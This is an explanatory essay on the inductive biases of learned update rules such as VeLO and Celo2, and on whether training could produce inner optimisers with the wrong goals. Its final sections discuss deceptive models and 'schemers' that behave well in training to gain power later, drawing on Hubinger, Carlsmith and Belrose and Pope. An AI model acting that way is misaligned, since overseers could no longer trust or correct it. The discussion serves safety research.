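Each of these comparisons needs a way to measure bias, and researchers who choose the test functions by hand may overlook important ones. Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2022), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, search for the functions automatically. They treat a learner as biased towards the functions that it generalises with low error, and find them by repeating three steps:

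1. A network called the meta-learner assigns a label to each input in a dataset.
2. The learner under study starts afresh and trains on about 30 of these labelled inputs.
3. The researchers measure its error on the other inputs and adjust the meta-learner to reduce that error.

The easiest function to learn would give every input the same label, so the score also penalises the meta-learner if its labels are not spread evenly between −1 and 1. To find more functions, Dorrell and colleagues trained further meta-learners, penalising them if their functions overlapped with earlier ones. They checked the method on learners whose biases were already known from theory. It found a linear function for linear regression. For a network with fixed random first-layer weights, it found one of the smoothest patterns on a sphere, as the theory predicts.

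The same method can isolate the effect of one design choice. The researchers train two learners that differ only in that choice, and the meta-learner searches for labels that one generalises much better than the other. For a learned update rule, the two learners could be identical networks, one trained with the rule as it was before meta-training and the other with the meta-trained rule. The meta-learner would then search for functions that meta-training had made easier to learn.

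Dorrell and colleagues also found what appears to be a real interaction, in a model of the circuit that fruit flies use to judge odours. In flies, the inputs to this circuit form groups, and a neuron that connects to one member of a group is likely to connect to others. Adding this grouping to the model made it generalise from one member of a group to another only when the input connections also had to be positive. Without that restriction, one member of a group can activate a neuron while another inhibits it. Testing the grouping alone would therefore not have revealed its role.

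The method becomes unreliable when the two learners are very similar, as they often are when only one design element changes. The functions it finds can also be hard to interpret if the inputs are complex, such as photographs. The forum post *qapr 4 inductive biases* raises a related difficulty for a theoretical method that lists the functions a new network learns most easily. The post argues that ranking those functions by frequency is easy, but ranking them by how much they would incline the network "towards liking geese" is much harder.

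### Tracing cognitive biases in language models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a crossed comparison to study cognitive biases in real language models. Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgement similar to those people make. These are biases of trained models, not of optimisers, but the problem of finding their source is the same.

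To test for anchoring, for example, the researchers ask a model what percentage of a resource to allocate, then ask again after mentioning a figure such as 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model shows the expected human bias.

One study fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. It repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. If pretraining matters more than the instructions, models that share a pretrained base should have more similar bias scores than models that share an instruction dataset. The reverse should hold if the instructions matter more.

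| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The silhouette score measures how well the groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, where a value near zero means that they overlap heavily. Models with different pretraining were about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, compared with about 4% for instruction data. Pretraining had the larger effect, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. When the analysis used separate scores for individual scenarios, both groupings were statistically significant, with silhouette scores of 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data.

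Measuring a bias before fine-tuning can be misleading, as belief bias shows. Belief bias occurs when existing beliefs affect judgements about whether an argument is logically valid. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 on one measure and T5 scored −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. After fine-tuning on their original instructions, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. The pretrained model thus largely determined the direction of a bias that was not measurable until after fine-tuning.

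In this study, "pretraining" includes architecture as well as training data, because OLMo and T5 differ in both and the comparison cannot separate them. The researchers also fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and this might have limited the effect of the instructions. However, they found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fully fine-tuned. Random seeds also had some effect. Even when averaged over three seeds, the bias scores correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

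### Causes and intentions

The main objection to using these experiments to tell designed biases from emergent ones is that they test what causes a bias, but whether it is designed also depends on what people intended. If one team picks Shampoo to reduce forgetting and another picks it for speed, every test gives the same results for both, although only the first team designed the bias.

Experiments on the learned update rule alone cannot show whether a bias was designed, because they don't reveal what the designers wanted. Records such as papers and design notes show their aim. Researchers can combine these with an intervention, such as removing the relevant design element, to find out whether that choice produced the bias.

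| | The intervention changes the bias | The intervention does not change the bias |
|---|---|---|
| **The designers recorded this aim** | Evidence that the bias is designed | The attempt failed, or the bias has another source |
| **The designers recorded a different aim** | Evidence that the bias is unintended or emergent | The source is elsewhere |

Both kinds of evidence exist for max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of an image. Mingard and colleagues say it was designed to improve the inductive bias of convolutional networks. When they added it to a network that classified pictures of clothing, the average test error under Adam fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. The most accurate labelling they found also became more likely, both with Adam and in their estimate for random weights. The improvement matches the stated aim, and at least some of it comes from the architecture.

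By contrast, Adam includes the constant ε for numerical stability, and the constant's effect on which separator Adam reaches appears unintended.

Records of design aims may be incomplete. Researchers also sometimes explain a choice only after seeing the results, so a statement written before the experiment is better evidence. Many recorded aims are too general to show that a specific bias was designed. For example, a team that wants "good generalisation" has not designed every preference that helps to achieve it.

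In the first crossed example, task set 1 added 0.5 to the bias score whichever architecture the researchers used. The bias is designed if they chose those tasks to produce it, but emergent if they chose them because they took little compute to run, even though the scores are the same in both cases.

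## Do learned update rules keep their biases on new tasks and longer runs?

A frozen update rule is the same function on every task, but its biases can change with its inputs. In the earlier example, gradient descent with each entry of the gradient capped at 1 ends at about (1.57, 1.72) on w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the two weights are nearly equal. If the target is 0.5 instead of 5, no entry of the gradient ever exceeds 1, so the cap has no effect. The rule then loses its bias towards nearly equal weights and ends at (0.1, 0.2), the same point as plain gradient descent.

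A step size can also suit one model and fail on a larger one. Suppose a rule always subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from the weights, and the model's output is the sum of its n weights. If the loss is half the squared error, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1n. The error halves at every step with 5 weights, but with 30 it doubles and changes sign, so training diverges. Similarly, a rule that has learned to shrink its steps to almost nothing by step 1,000 will make little progress during the rest of a 100,000-step run.

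Learned update rules sometimes transfer between two tasks in only one direction. *Learn2Hop* (2021) applied learned optimisers to arrangements of atoms. Rules meta-trained on a simple model of the forces between atoms also worked on a model of silicon, where they beat Adam and a hand-written method called FIRE. But those meta-trained on silicon found very poor solutions on the simple model, probably because the edges of the simulated space work differently in the two problems.

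### VeLO and the length of a run

Meta-training a rule on many more tasks is one way to make it transfer. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) did this in *VeLO*, using about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning). Moudgil and colleagues estimate that this is roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

For each tensor, VeLO uses a recurrent network that takes summary statistics, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, and sets the weights of a tiny second network, which computes the update for each parameter. VeLO was meta-trained to minimise the training loss at the end of the run, so a model trained with it can plateau or even get worse for a while before reaching a low final loss.

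VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks in a benchmark of fairly small tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single run of VeLO also beat a version of Adam given 1,000 tuning trials per task. The tasks were similar to those used in meta-training.

VeLO's user has to state the total number of steps in advance, which *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) lists among the optimiser's caveats. Metz and colleagues trained two small networks with stated lengths from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. At every length, the loss dropped sharply just before the end. Step sizes rose quickly at the start of a run and then gradually decayed.

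The researchers say this schedule came entirely from meta-training. But they gave the rule the fraction of the run completed so that it could learn a schedule, which makes the bias partly designed. That input also explains why the late drop carries over to other run lengths. The fraction indicates how close a run is to its end, which a step count alone does not, since step 900 is near the end of a 1,000-step run but near the start of a 10,000-step one.

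The stated run length also causes trouble when someone extends a finished run. In meta-training, every run had started from random weights and stopped at the stated length. Metz and colleagues split 20,000-step runs in two on 620 tasks and compared four ways of continuing. Carrying on past the stated length gave the worst result on 52% of tasks. Raising the stated length to the new total was the best way to continue on 49%, but a single uninterrupted run beat it slightly more often than not. When VeLO took over a model that another optimiser had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately.

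Other changes from the meta-training tasks caused further problems:

| New condition | Result with VeLO |
|---|---|
| A vision transformer with 650 million parameters | Fell behind a heavily tuned Adam |
| A language model with 8 billion parameters | Unstable, and worse at each step than an untuned hand-written optimiser that used batches a quarter of the size |
| More than 200,000 steps on a chemistry task | Well ahead of a tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but worse than its own shorter runs from 200,000 |
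| Teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk | Much lower reward than Adam with one training method, and only standing still with another |
| Very large batches | Used batches about ten times as large as Adam could on small transformers, but showed no clear advantage at 100 million parameters |

Simple hand-written additions remedied some of these failures by keeping the model or the run within the range where the learned rule works. Many runs of the 100-million-parameter language model diverged because its internal signals kept growing, and a very small weight decay stopped this. For long runs, Metz and colleagues released a wrapper that combines gradients from several batches to keep the number of updates below 150,000.

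### Returning the step size to the user

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (*Celo*, 2025) cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours. They first meta-trained an update rule, then froze it and meta-trained a scheduler. The scheduler is a recurrent network that takes the loss and the run's progress as input and outputs one number that scales each step.

They also used the random rescaling of weights described earlier for Celo2. They divide a practice task's starting weights by a factor τ, then multiply the weights by τ each time the network uses them. The network starts out computing the same function, but under gradient descent the change has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by τ². With τ between 0.001 and 1,000, one small task can imitate learning rates that differ by a factor of a trillion.

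Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo outperformed VeLO and 15 hand-written optimisers on a varied set of new tasks. In *Celo2*, published in February 2026, Moudgil and colleagues say that Celo nevertheless failed to transfer to large tasks, and they blame the learned scheduler. Celo2 has no scheduler. Its basic update for each tensor is

step = η × d / RMS(d)

Here d is the learned network's output, RMS(d) is its root-mean-square size, and η is the step size set by the user. The network still determines the step's direction and the relative sizes of its entries, but dividing by RMS(d) removes anything the network learned in meta-training about overall step size, including a bias towards small steps acquired from short practice runs. The user also supplies the schedule, a short warm-up followed by a gradual decay.

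On the 1.3-billion-parameter language model mentioned earlier, Celo2 remained stable and outperformed tuned AdamW and VeLO, although it had only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues also used it to train a vision transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest run in its meta-training. Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO's meta-training had included vision transformers and runs of up to 200,000 steps. On three Atari games, Celo2 matched tuned AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at much lower scores.

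The language-model comparison with VeLO is uneven because Celo2's results are the best from a search over seven step sizes and three weight-decay values, while VeLO used its automatic settings. The comparison with AdamW is fairer because AdamW's settings drew on larger searches in earlier work. The 1.3-billion-parameter run used half as much text per parameter as the smaller runs because compute was limited.

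The tuned step sizes suggest that having people choose the step size again mattered a lot. The best value fell from 0.000464 for a model with 30 million parameters to 0.00002 for the one with 1.3 billion, a 23-fold difference, so any single value would have been far from the best for at least one of them. The best value for the largest model was the second smallest that the researchers tried. However, they tuned the step size in every ablation, so none of those experiments measures how much the tuning contributed.

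Normalising the update made tuning possible, and it also lowered validation loss when used during meta-training. On the 30-million-parameter model, the loss was 3.961 without normalisation, 3.992 with normalisation added only after meta-training, and 3.812 with normalisation during meta-training as well. Meta-training thus seems to produce a better update direction when it cannot adjust the overall step size.

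The full version of Celo2 also has other hand-designed parts. It uses Adam for some parameters and applies Muon's matrix operation to the learned update for the rest. Moudgil and colleagues tested a version that differs from Muon only in applying this operation to the learned update instead of ordinary momentum. On a language model with 124 million parameters, its final loss was 3.35588, compared with 3.35636 for Muon. It was ahead for most of the run, but the final gap of 0.0005 could easily be noise. A simpler version of Celo2, with neither Adam nor the matrix operation, also remained stable on this model but performed worse. The learned direction therefore transfers to much larger tasks, but on this test it had little advantage over momentum by the end of training.

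### Wider networks and longer practice runs

In the earlier example, where the model adds up n weights, dividing the step by n solves the width problem. A step of 0.5/n times the gradient halves the error at every width. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) derive a similar correction for real networks in *µLO*. They divide the learned update for each hidden layer by the number of inputs to that layer, and adjust the starting weights and the output layer to match. They prove that this keeps the network's behaviour comparable across widths, under certain assumptions about how weights and data line up during training.

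The rules were meta-trained on small image classifiers with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024, in runs of 1,000 steps. With the usual scaling, the internal signals of wider networks became very large after some steps, but with the corrected scaling they stayed at a similar size over the 500 steps measured. The corrected rules also worked better than uncorrected ones on networks five times as deep and runs 25 times as long as those in meta-training. The proof covers only width, so the improvements on depth and run length are experimental findings. The main results concern training loss, not which solutions the rules reached.

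Part of the benefit came from the meta-training tasks. A corrected rule meta-trained on all three widths did better on wide networks and in 5,000-step runs than one meta-trained only at width 128.

Huang and colleagues tackled long runs more directly in July 2026. Ordinary meta-training starts each practice run from random weights, so it keeps returning to the early steps, which a rule learns to handle fairly quickly. Their method saves the lowest-loss state from a practice run and starts the next run from it with probability 0.8. A series of runs can then reach much later steps than a single run could. When they raised this probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the latest step reached rose from 5,153 to 91,221.

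Because the rule would otherwise face late stages of training before it could handle the early ones, Huang and colleagues combined this method with the imitation of a hand-written optimiser described earlier. They then trained two image models for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with these validation accuracies:

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
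|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Parameter-by-parameter rule | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| The same rule with the new meta-training | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with the new meta-training | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The parameter-by-parameter rule improved much more than Celo2, which suggests Celo2's structure had already prevented many of the failures on long runs. Celo2 with the new meta-training reached a lower validation loss than both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues say their rules transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-written optimisers. They meta-trained on only four tiny image tasks, for less than seven GPU-hours per rule, and expect larger-scale meta-training to help.

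Their image experiments also provide a rare clue about which solutions learned rules favour. The learned rules tended to overfit with the amount of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) that suited AdamW. They did best with six random changes per image, compared with four for AdamW. The learned rules may therefore be more prone than AdamW to fit details of the training images. This result doesn't show that the tendency came from meta-training, because nobody measured it in the rules beforehand.

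### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

VeLO and Celo2 turn gradients into weight changes. In reinforcement learning, a learned rule can also determine what an agent learns to predict. Researchers usually specify this by hand, for example by training the agent to predict its future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) called it an open question whether a learned rule could find alternatives to such basic concepts.

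*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a learned update rule in which meta-training determined what some predictions meant. The paper reports that these predictions came to carry information about upcoming large rewards and about the future entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices across actions. The designers built in the capacity to make extra predictions, but what those predictions represented emerged during meta-training.

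*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that a rule called Disco57 had an interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the results) of 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of environments that were not used to discover it. A second rule, Disco103, performed even better after meta-training on a wider range of environments.

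The discovered rule therefore still worked in new environments, but its biases may or may not have transferred. A good score on NetHack does not show that the rule's predictions meant the same thing there as on Atari. Researchers could check by testing how well the same predictions forecast policy entropy and large rewards in each environment.

### Optimisers that train other optimisers

Meta-training is itself an optimisation problem, so a learned rule can do that job too. Repeated use might then strengthen a bias or weaken it. As a simple model, let bₖ be the strength of a bias in the k-th generation of rules, with

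bₖ₊₁ = a bₖ + c

where a is the share of the bias that one generation passes on and c is the amount that meta-training adds each time. If a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, a bias of 0.8 falls to 0.5, then to 0.35, and eventually settles at 0.2. If a is 1.2 and c is zero, a bias of 0.1 grows to about 0.62 in ten generations.

The value of a depends partly on how many settings of θ achieve the best score on the meta-objective. If only one does and meta-training finds it, the bias of the rule used for meta-training has no effect on the final θ. But if many settings score equally well, just as many pairs of weights fit w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 exactly, that rule's bias can affect which one the next generation ends up with.

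*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reports that a learned optimiser could train new learned optimisers from scratch, and compares this to a compiler that compiles its own code. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used no hand-written optimiser at any stage. They started with ten randomly initialised learned optimisers and used them to train one another. About every three hours, they compared two of the optimisers on 100 tasks and kept the better one's parameters, along with the optimiser that was training it.

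At first, the optimisers diverged or learned slowly. After several days, some had become about as good as Adam with one fixed learning rate. Progress then sped up because the optimisers were better at training each other. By the end of the ten-day experiment, which used 500,000 processor cores, the population had produced optimisers that beat Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task. This comparison used the same kinds of tasks as the meta-training.

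Selection in such a population should remove biases that slow training, such as a tendency to take very small steps. It cannot act on a preference between solutions with the same loss. In a population of only ten, such a preference could still spread by chance, because each copy of a winner has all its biases, whether or not they helped it win.

Metz and colleagues later tried a similar experiment with VeLO, without a population. On some small problems, VeLO trained simple learned optimisers at least as well as tuned Adam did. But it failed to train a new copy of its own design, diverging after about 500 steps of meta-training on a cluster of roughly 4,000 machines. When they replaced that design with an older one from 2020, VeLO kept improving it. They suggest that VeLO failed on its own architecture because it is too unlike the models in its meta-training, and conclude that self-improving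 optimisers were not yet feasible.

The population experiment and the VeLO tests both measured how well the optimisers reduced loss, so they give no estimate of a. To estimate it, researchers could start several lines of optimisers from rules with different known biases, keep the tasks and meta-objective the same, and measure those biases in every generation. If the biases became more alike across lines, that would suggest that the initial biases fade over generations. Running the experiment with and without selection would show how much of the change came from selecting the best-performing optimisers.

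## Why would training produce an optimiser inside a network, and would it keep its goal?

Meta-training produces an optimiser by design. Training a network to play a game or predict text doesn't explicitly call for one, so an inner optimiser would have to arise because it helps with the task. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues set out the main reasons to expect this. Their argument was theoretical, and they expected inner optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since looked for optimisers inside trained transformers, but the argument is easiest to assess separately from that work.

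### When an inner search pays off

The base optimiser can find good behaviour during training, by tuning the weights until the network contains good rules of thumb, or the network can find it while running, by searching for a good action in the situation at hand. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but chess has far too many positions for that. The best chess programs of 2019 combined learned judgements with a hand-written search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like one to play well.

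They turn this into a small model, which measures optimisation in bits. One bit halves the set of candidates, so ten bits pick out one candidate in 1,024. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which calls for completely different behaviour, and the base optimiser has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building an inner search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs, and spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. Each situation then receives

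(P − f(x))/N + x

The inner search contributes all x bits in each situation because it handles only one at a time. Under the model's assumptions, the base optimiser picks the x that maximises this total, with f(x) no larger than P.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. If, for example, f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, the derivative of the total is 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2. x cannot exceed 100, where the budget runs out.

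| Situations N | Best x | Bits per situation from tuning | Total | Total without an inner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 situations, the inner search adds almost nothing. From 200 situations onwards, it does all the work.

The numbers depend heavily on f. If each extra bit of search doubles the number of bits required, so that f(x) = 2ˣ, the best x for 100 situations is about 7, while tuning supplies about 99 bits. If a search instead requires 2,000 bits before it does anything, plus another x², it isn't worth building until N reaches 90, where the best x jumps from 0 to 45.

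Several assumptions carry the result:

- The situations have nothing in common. If one rule of thumb works in many of them, tuning goes much further than the formula allows.
- The cost of building a search does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues defend this on the grounds that search is a general algorithm, but accept that it cannot be exactly true.
- A bit of tuning is worth as much as a bit of search, and the base optimiser finds the best split between them.
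- Running the search costs nothing, up to some maximum that the network's computing power sets.
- Every bit of inner search serves the training objective. The model therefore has no bearing on whether the network's goal is the right one.

N is also vague, because people can divide the same environment into situations more or less finely. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and many of its simplifications questionable. The model gives a reason to expect more inner search as tasks become more varied, but no way to calculate when a real network would become an optimiser.

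### Short programs and reachable ones

A separate argument starts from training's tendency to favour simple solutions. In a maze with 1,000 junctions, each offering a left or a right turn, listing the correct turns takes 1,000 bits, and a maze with more junctions takes more. A program that searches any maze for a way out has a fixed length. If the base optimiser favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might therefore find a general maze solver even when training contains only one maze.

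This argument favours short, general procedures, and only some of those are optimisers. The rule "keep one hand on the wall" is very short and gets through any maze whose walls are all connected, but it never compares candidate paths against an objective. Compression makes an inner optimiser more likely only where search is among the shortest ways to do the task. Hubinger and colleagues think predicting people may be such a task. People often pursue goals, so a network that predicts them may need machinery for reasoning about goals, which it could then reuse.

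The base optimiser must also be able to reach the solution. Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so it needs a path along which performance mostly improves, and half a search algorithm may be useless. In the example above, the best x at N = 90 is 45, but the fixed 2,000 bits mean that every small step away from zero makes the total worse. A base optimiser that takes only small improving steps would therefore stay at zero.

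An inner search uses computation every time the network runs, whereas stored rules of thumb need it only during training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on running time to discourage inner optimisers, although they expect a penalty on program length to favour them. They also suggest that training on narrow tasks, or building a search into the system, could make it less useful for the network to develop its own search.

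### Which goal would it have?

The base optimiser scores a network's behaviour, so the mesa-objective affects the score only through behaviour. Suppose an agent can press a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns the lamp on. The reward depends on the lamp. An agent whose goal is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose goal is to light the lamp, so both get the same score. The reward's timing is a clue that it depends on the lamp, since it arrives with the light and not with the press. But the clue need not affect the agent's goal, because both goals already produce the rewarded behaviour.

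As in the maze with red doors, the data alone don't determine the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues discuss simplicity, speed and the order in which a network learns things as other possible factors.

Simplicity matters because many more wrong goals than right ones fit the training data, so some of the wrong ones are probably simpler. "Risks from Learned Optimization" compares this with evolution. Food and pain are closely tied to sensory input, so a brain can represent them simply. Early humans could not observe DNA, so a goal of spreading their genes would have required an inborn concept of it.

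A penalty on computation time favours goals that take little computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain gives the child a reason to avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation. So although a time penalty could make an inner optimiser less likely to arise, it could also make any that does arise more likely to pursue a proxy, which is something that correlated with the intended goal during training.

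The order of learning may also favour proxies. To pursue a proxy, a network has to predict how its actions affect that proxy. Pursuing the intended goal by way of the proxy also requires a model of how the proxy affects the goal. That model is useless until the network can predict its effect on the proxy, so the network would probably become good at pursuing the proxy first. Further training might correct this. Hubinger and colleagues call the argument informal, and it only works if the network's computation separates cleanly into these parts.

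More varied training can rule out wrong goals, but it is hard to know how much variety is enough. Suppose training reaches goals with shorter descriptions more easily. An intended goal that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million shorter alternatives, and one that takes 30 bits has about a billion. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that ruling out every alternative gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complex. But the number of training situations need not grow that fast. If each new situation ruled out half of the remaining alternatives, about 20 situations would be enough to rule out a million. The alternatives that are hard to rule out are those that match the intended goal in almost every situation, because a new situation is unlikely to distinguish them from it.

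### Would selecting for speed help?

Paul Christiano raised a related problem in *Open question*. If someone searches for an algorithm that made good predictions in the past and uses it to predict the future, the search might find one that pursues its own goal and predicts well only because doing so gets it selected. In other circumstances, that algorithm might give predictions that serve its goal instead. Christiano asked whether this could happen if the search always returned a minimal circuit, the smallest arrangement of logic gates that does the task.

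The simplest program for a complex task might be a short search algorithm with a short, wrong goal, which performs well in training because that helps it to pursue the goal later. There is a reason to hope that training could not produce such a program. It would have to keep checking whether training is over, so it should be slower than a program without a hidden goal, which can skip the check.

Evan Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that this hope fails if two assumptions hold. He calls a model "deceptive" if it does well in training and then fails in a harmful way.

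1. Assume that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit works by learning. It searches for a good model for the task in front of it, then runs that model. "Classify this image, given these labelled examples" might be such a task.
2. Assume that on at least one task in the set, the search finds a deceptive model.
3. Now combine the whole set into one large task, which starts by drawing one of the original tasks at random. A circuit does well on the combined task exactly when it does well on average over the set, so the smallest circuit is the same as before. On some draws, it runs the deceptive model.

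The weak point is that speed is not passed on. The fastest way to find a model need not find the fastest model.

In the comments, one critic questions the assumption about learning. The critic argues that people use machine learning because they cannot write a program that recognises images, but that such a program would be faster than one that has to learn first. Hubinger answers that stored solutions take up more room with every task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If each stored solution took 1,000 gates and the learning procedure took a million, the stored solutions would take less room until there were 1,000 tasks. The critic accepts that a plain table of solutions eventually becomes the worse option, but still expects good shortcuts to outperform a search.

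Another commenter points out that the proof does not depend on the meaning of "deceptive" or on the claim that the circuit performs a search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, the smallest circuit for the combined task has it too. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the assumptions, and neither side of the exchange establishes whether they are true. The result also does not apply directly to ordinary training. A standard feed-forward network performs the same number of operations whatever its weights are, so gradient descent does not select for speed, except that the network's depth limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence.

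### Do larger models escape these biases?

If biases help to determine a network's goal, it matters whether they fade as models grow. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger argues that machine learning differs from Bayesian statistics, where the influence of the starting assumptions fades as data accumulate. His evidence is double descent, in which test error falls as a model gets larger, rises near the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Every model beyond that size fits the training data perfectly, so Hubinger concludes that any further improvement must come from inductive bias. He adds that if the bias is roughly towards simplicity, the larger models have found simpler solutions. On his account, this removes one reason to think that large models would not need a compact procedure such as an inner optimiser.

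The one-equation example shows why model size and data have opposite effects on how much the optimiser's bias matters. Adding a second example that requires w₁ = 2 leaves only one exact fit, (2, 1.5), so the bias no longer matters. If the model then gains a third weight that affects its outputs, there is again a line of solutions. Rohin Shah argues more generally, in the comments on Hubinger's post, that the effect of bias should shrink with more data at a fixed model size and grow with model size on fixed data. If both grow, the net effect depends on which grows faster.

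Other comments question the evidence. One commenter notes that double descent appears only when training goes on far longer than necessary. Many people regularise by stopping once performance on held-out data no longer improves, and larger models then get steadily better, with no rise in error at intermediate sizes. Hubinger replies that larger models still seem to have better inductive biases. The commenter does not dispute this, but objects to a sharp boundary between sizes where growth helps a model fit the data and sizes where it improves the bias. Shah doubts that the boundary matters for powerful systems, because he expects them to be too small to fit all their training data. He adds that the case for inner optimisers should not rest on double descent, since he counts human brains as inner optimisers and they are also too small to fit all their data.

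John Maxwell's objection in the same comments seems more serious, because it concerns what "simple" means. Some researchers call a function simple if it has a short description, others if it changes smoothly. A tall square wave takes few words to describe but is not smooth. Penalising large weights, a common form of regularisation, makes a function smoother without shortening its description. The compression argument for inner optimisers concerns description length. If gradient descent mainly favours smoothness, evidence that larger models are "simpler" gives little support to the claim that they are more likely to contain an optimiser.

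### Counting the possible goals

Some people have tried to estimate the chance of a wrong goal without knowing the biases of training. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of this reasoning: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Only a few of the possible goals of a very capable AI system are compatible with human survival, so on this reasoning the system will probably have a goal that is not.

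Joe Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a system that behaves well in training so that it can gain power and pursue other aims later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, whereas a system that behaves well for any other reason needs a fairly specific goal. Carlsmith prefers a looser form of the argument, that scheming is worth taking seriously because there are many ways to end up with a schemer. He admits that this is not especially principled.

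Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the training problems is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong. Trained networks still generalise, even though they can represent functions that do not. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These networks lay close to one found by ordinary training, which scored 98.5% on new data.

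Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat outcomes as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, a die is equally likely to land on each of its six faces, but not equally likely to come to rest at every possible angle, since it almost never stops on a corner.

Defenders of counting respond that the addition example counts functions, when it should count programs or settings of the weights. Suppose a program is a 10-bit file, and any bits a function does not need can take any value. Then 128 files implement a function that needs 3 bits, but only 4 implement one that needs 8. If every file is equally likely, simpler functions are more likely. This count predicts that networks generalise, which matches the results of the experiments that drew weights at random.

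The same method works for goals. If the intended goal needs 8 bits, it has 4 files, and if three wrong goals need 5 bits each, they have 96 files in all, or 96% of the total. If the intended goal needs only 4 bits, it has 64 files and the wrong goals' share drops to 60%. There are three wrong goals in both cases, so their share depends on the goals' lengths as well as the number of wrong goals. Nobody has measured such lengths in a real network, and it is unclear whether gradient descent picks solutions in proportion to such counts.

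One defender adds, in the comments on the post, that scheming differs from failing to generalise. Every new addition problem rules out some of the functions, but a schemer would behave well in training whatever its long-term goal, so more training data would not narrow down those goals. An opposing commenter cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, although countless strange goals would still have fitted the data. The experiment is evidence against a simple count of goals, but it has less to do with scheming, which requires a system that understands its own training. The defender of counting agrees that this agent was nowhere near having that understanding.

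Belrose and Pope also question whether a network would have a goal in the required sense. They imagine a hospital planning system that generates many plans with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick something odd that happens to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never performing surgery, rather than start plotting to prevent lawsuits. A system can therefore search for high scores on an internal objective without pursuing that objective coherently in the world. Hubinger and colleagues had assumed that search provides enough structure to expect coherent goals, but acknowledged that this needed more work.

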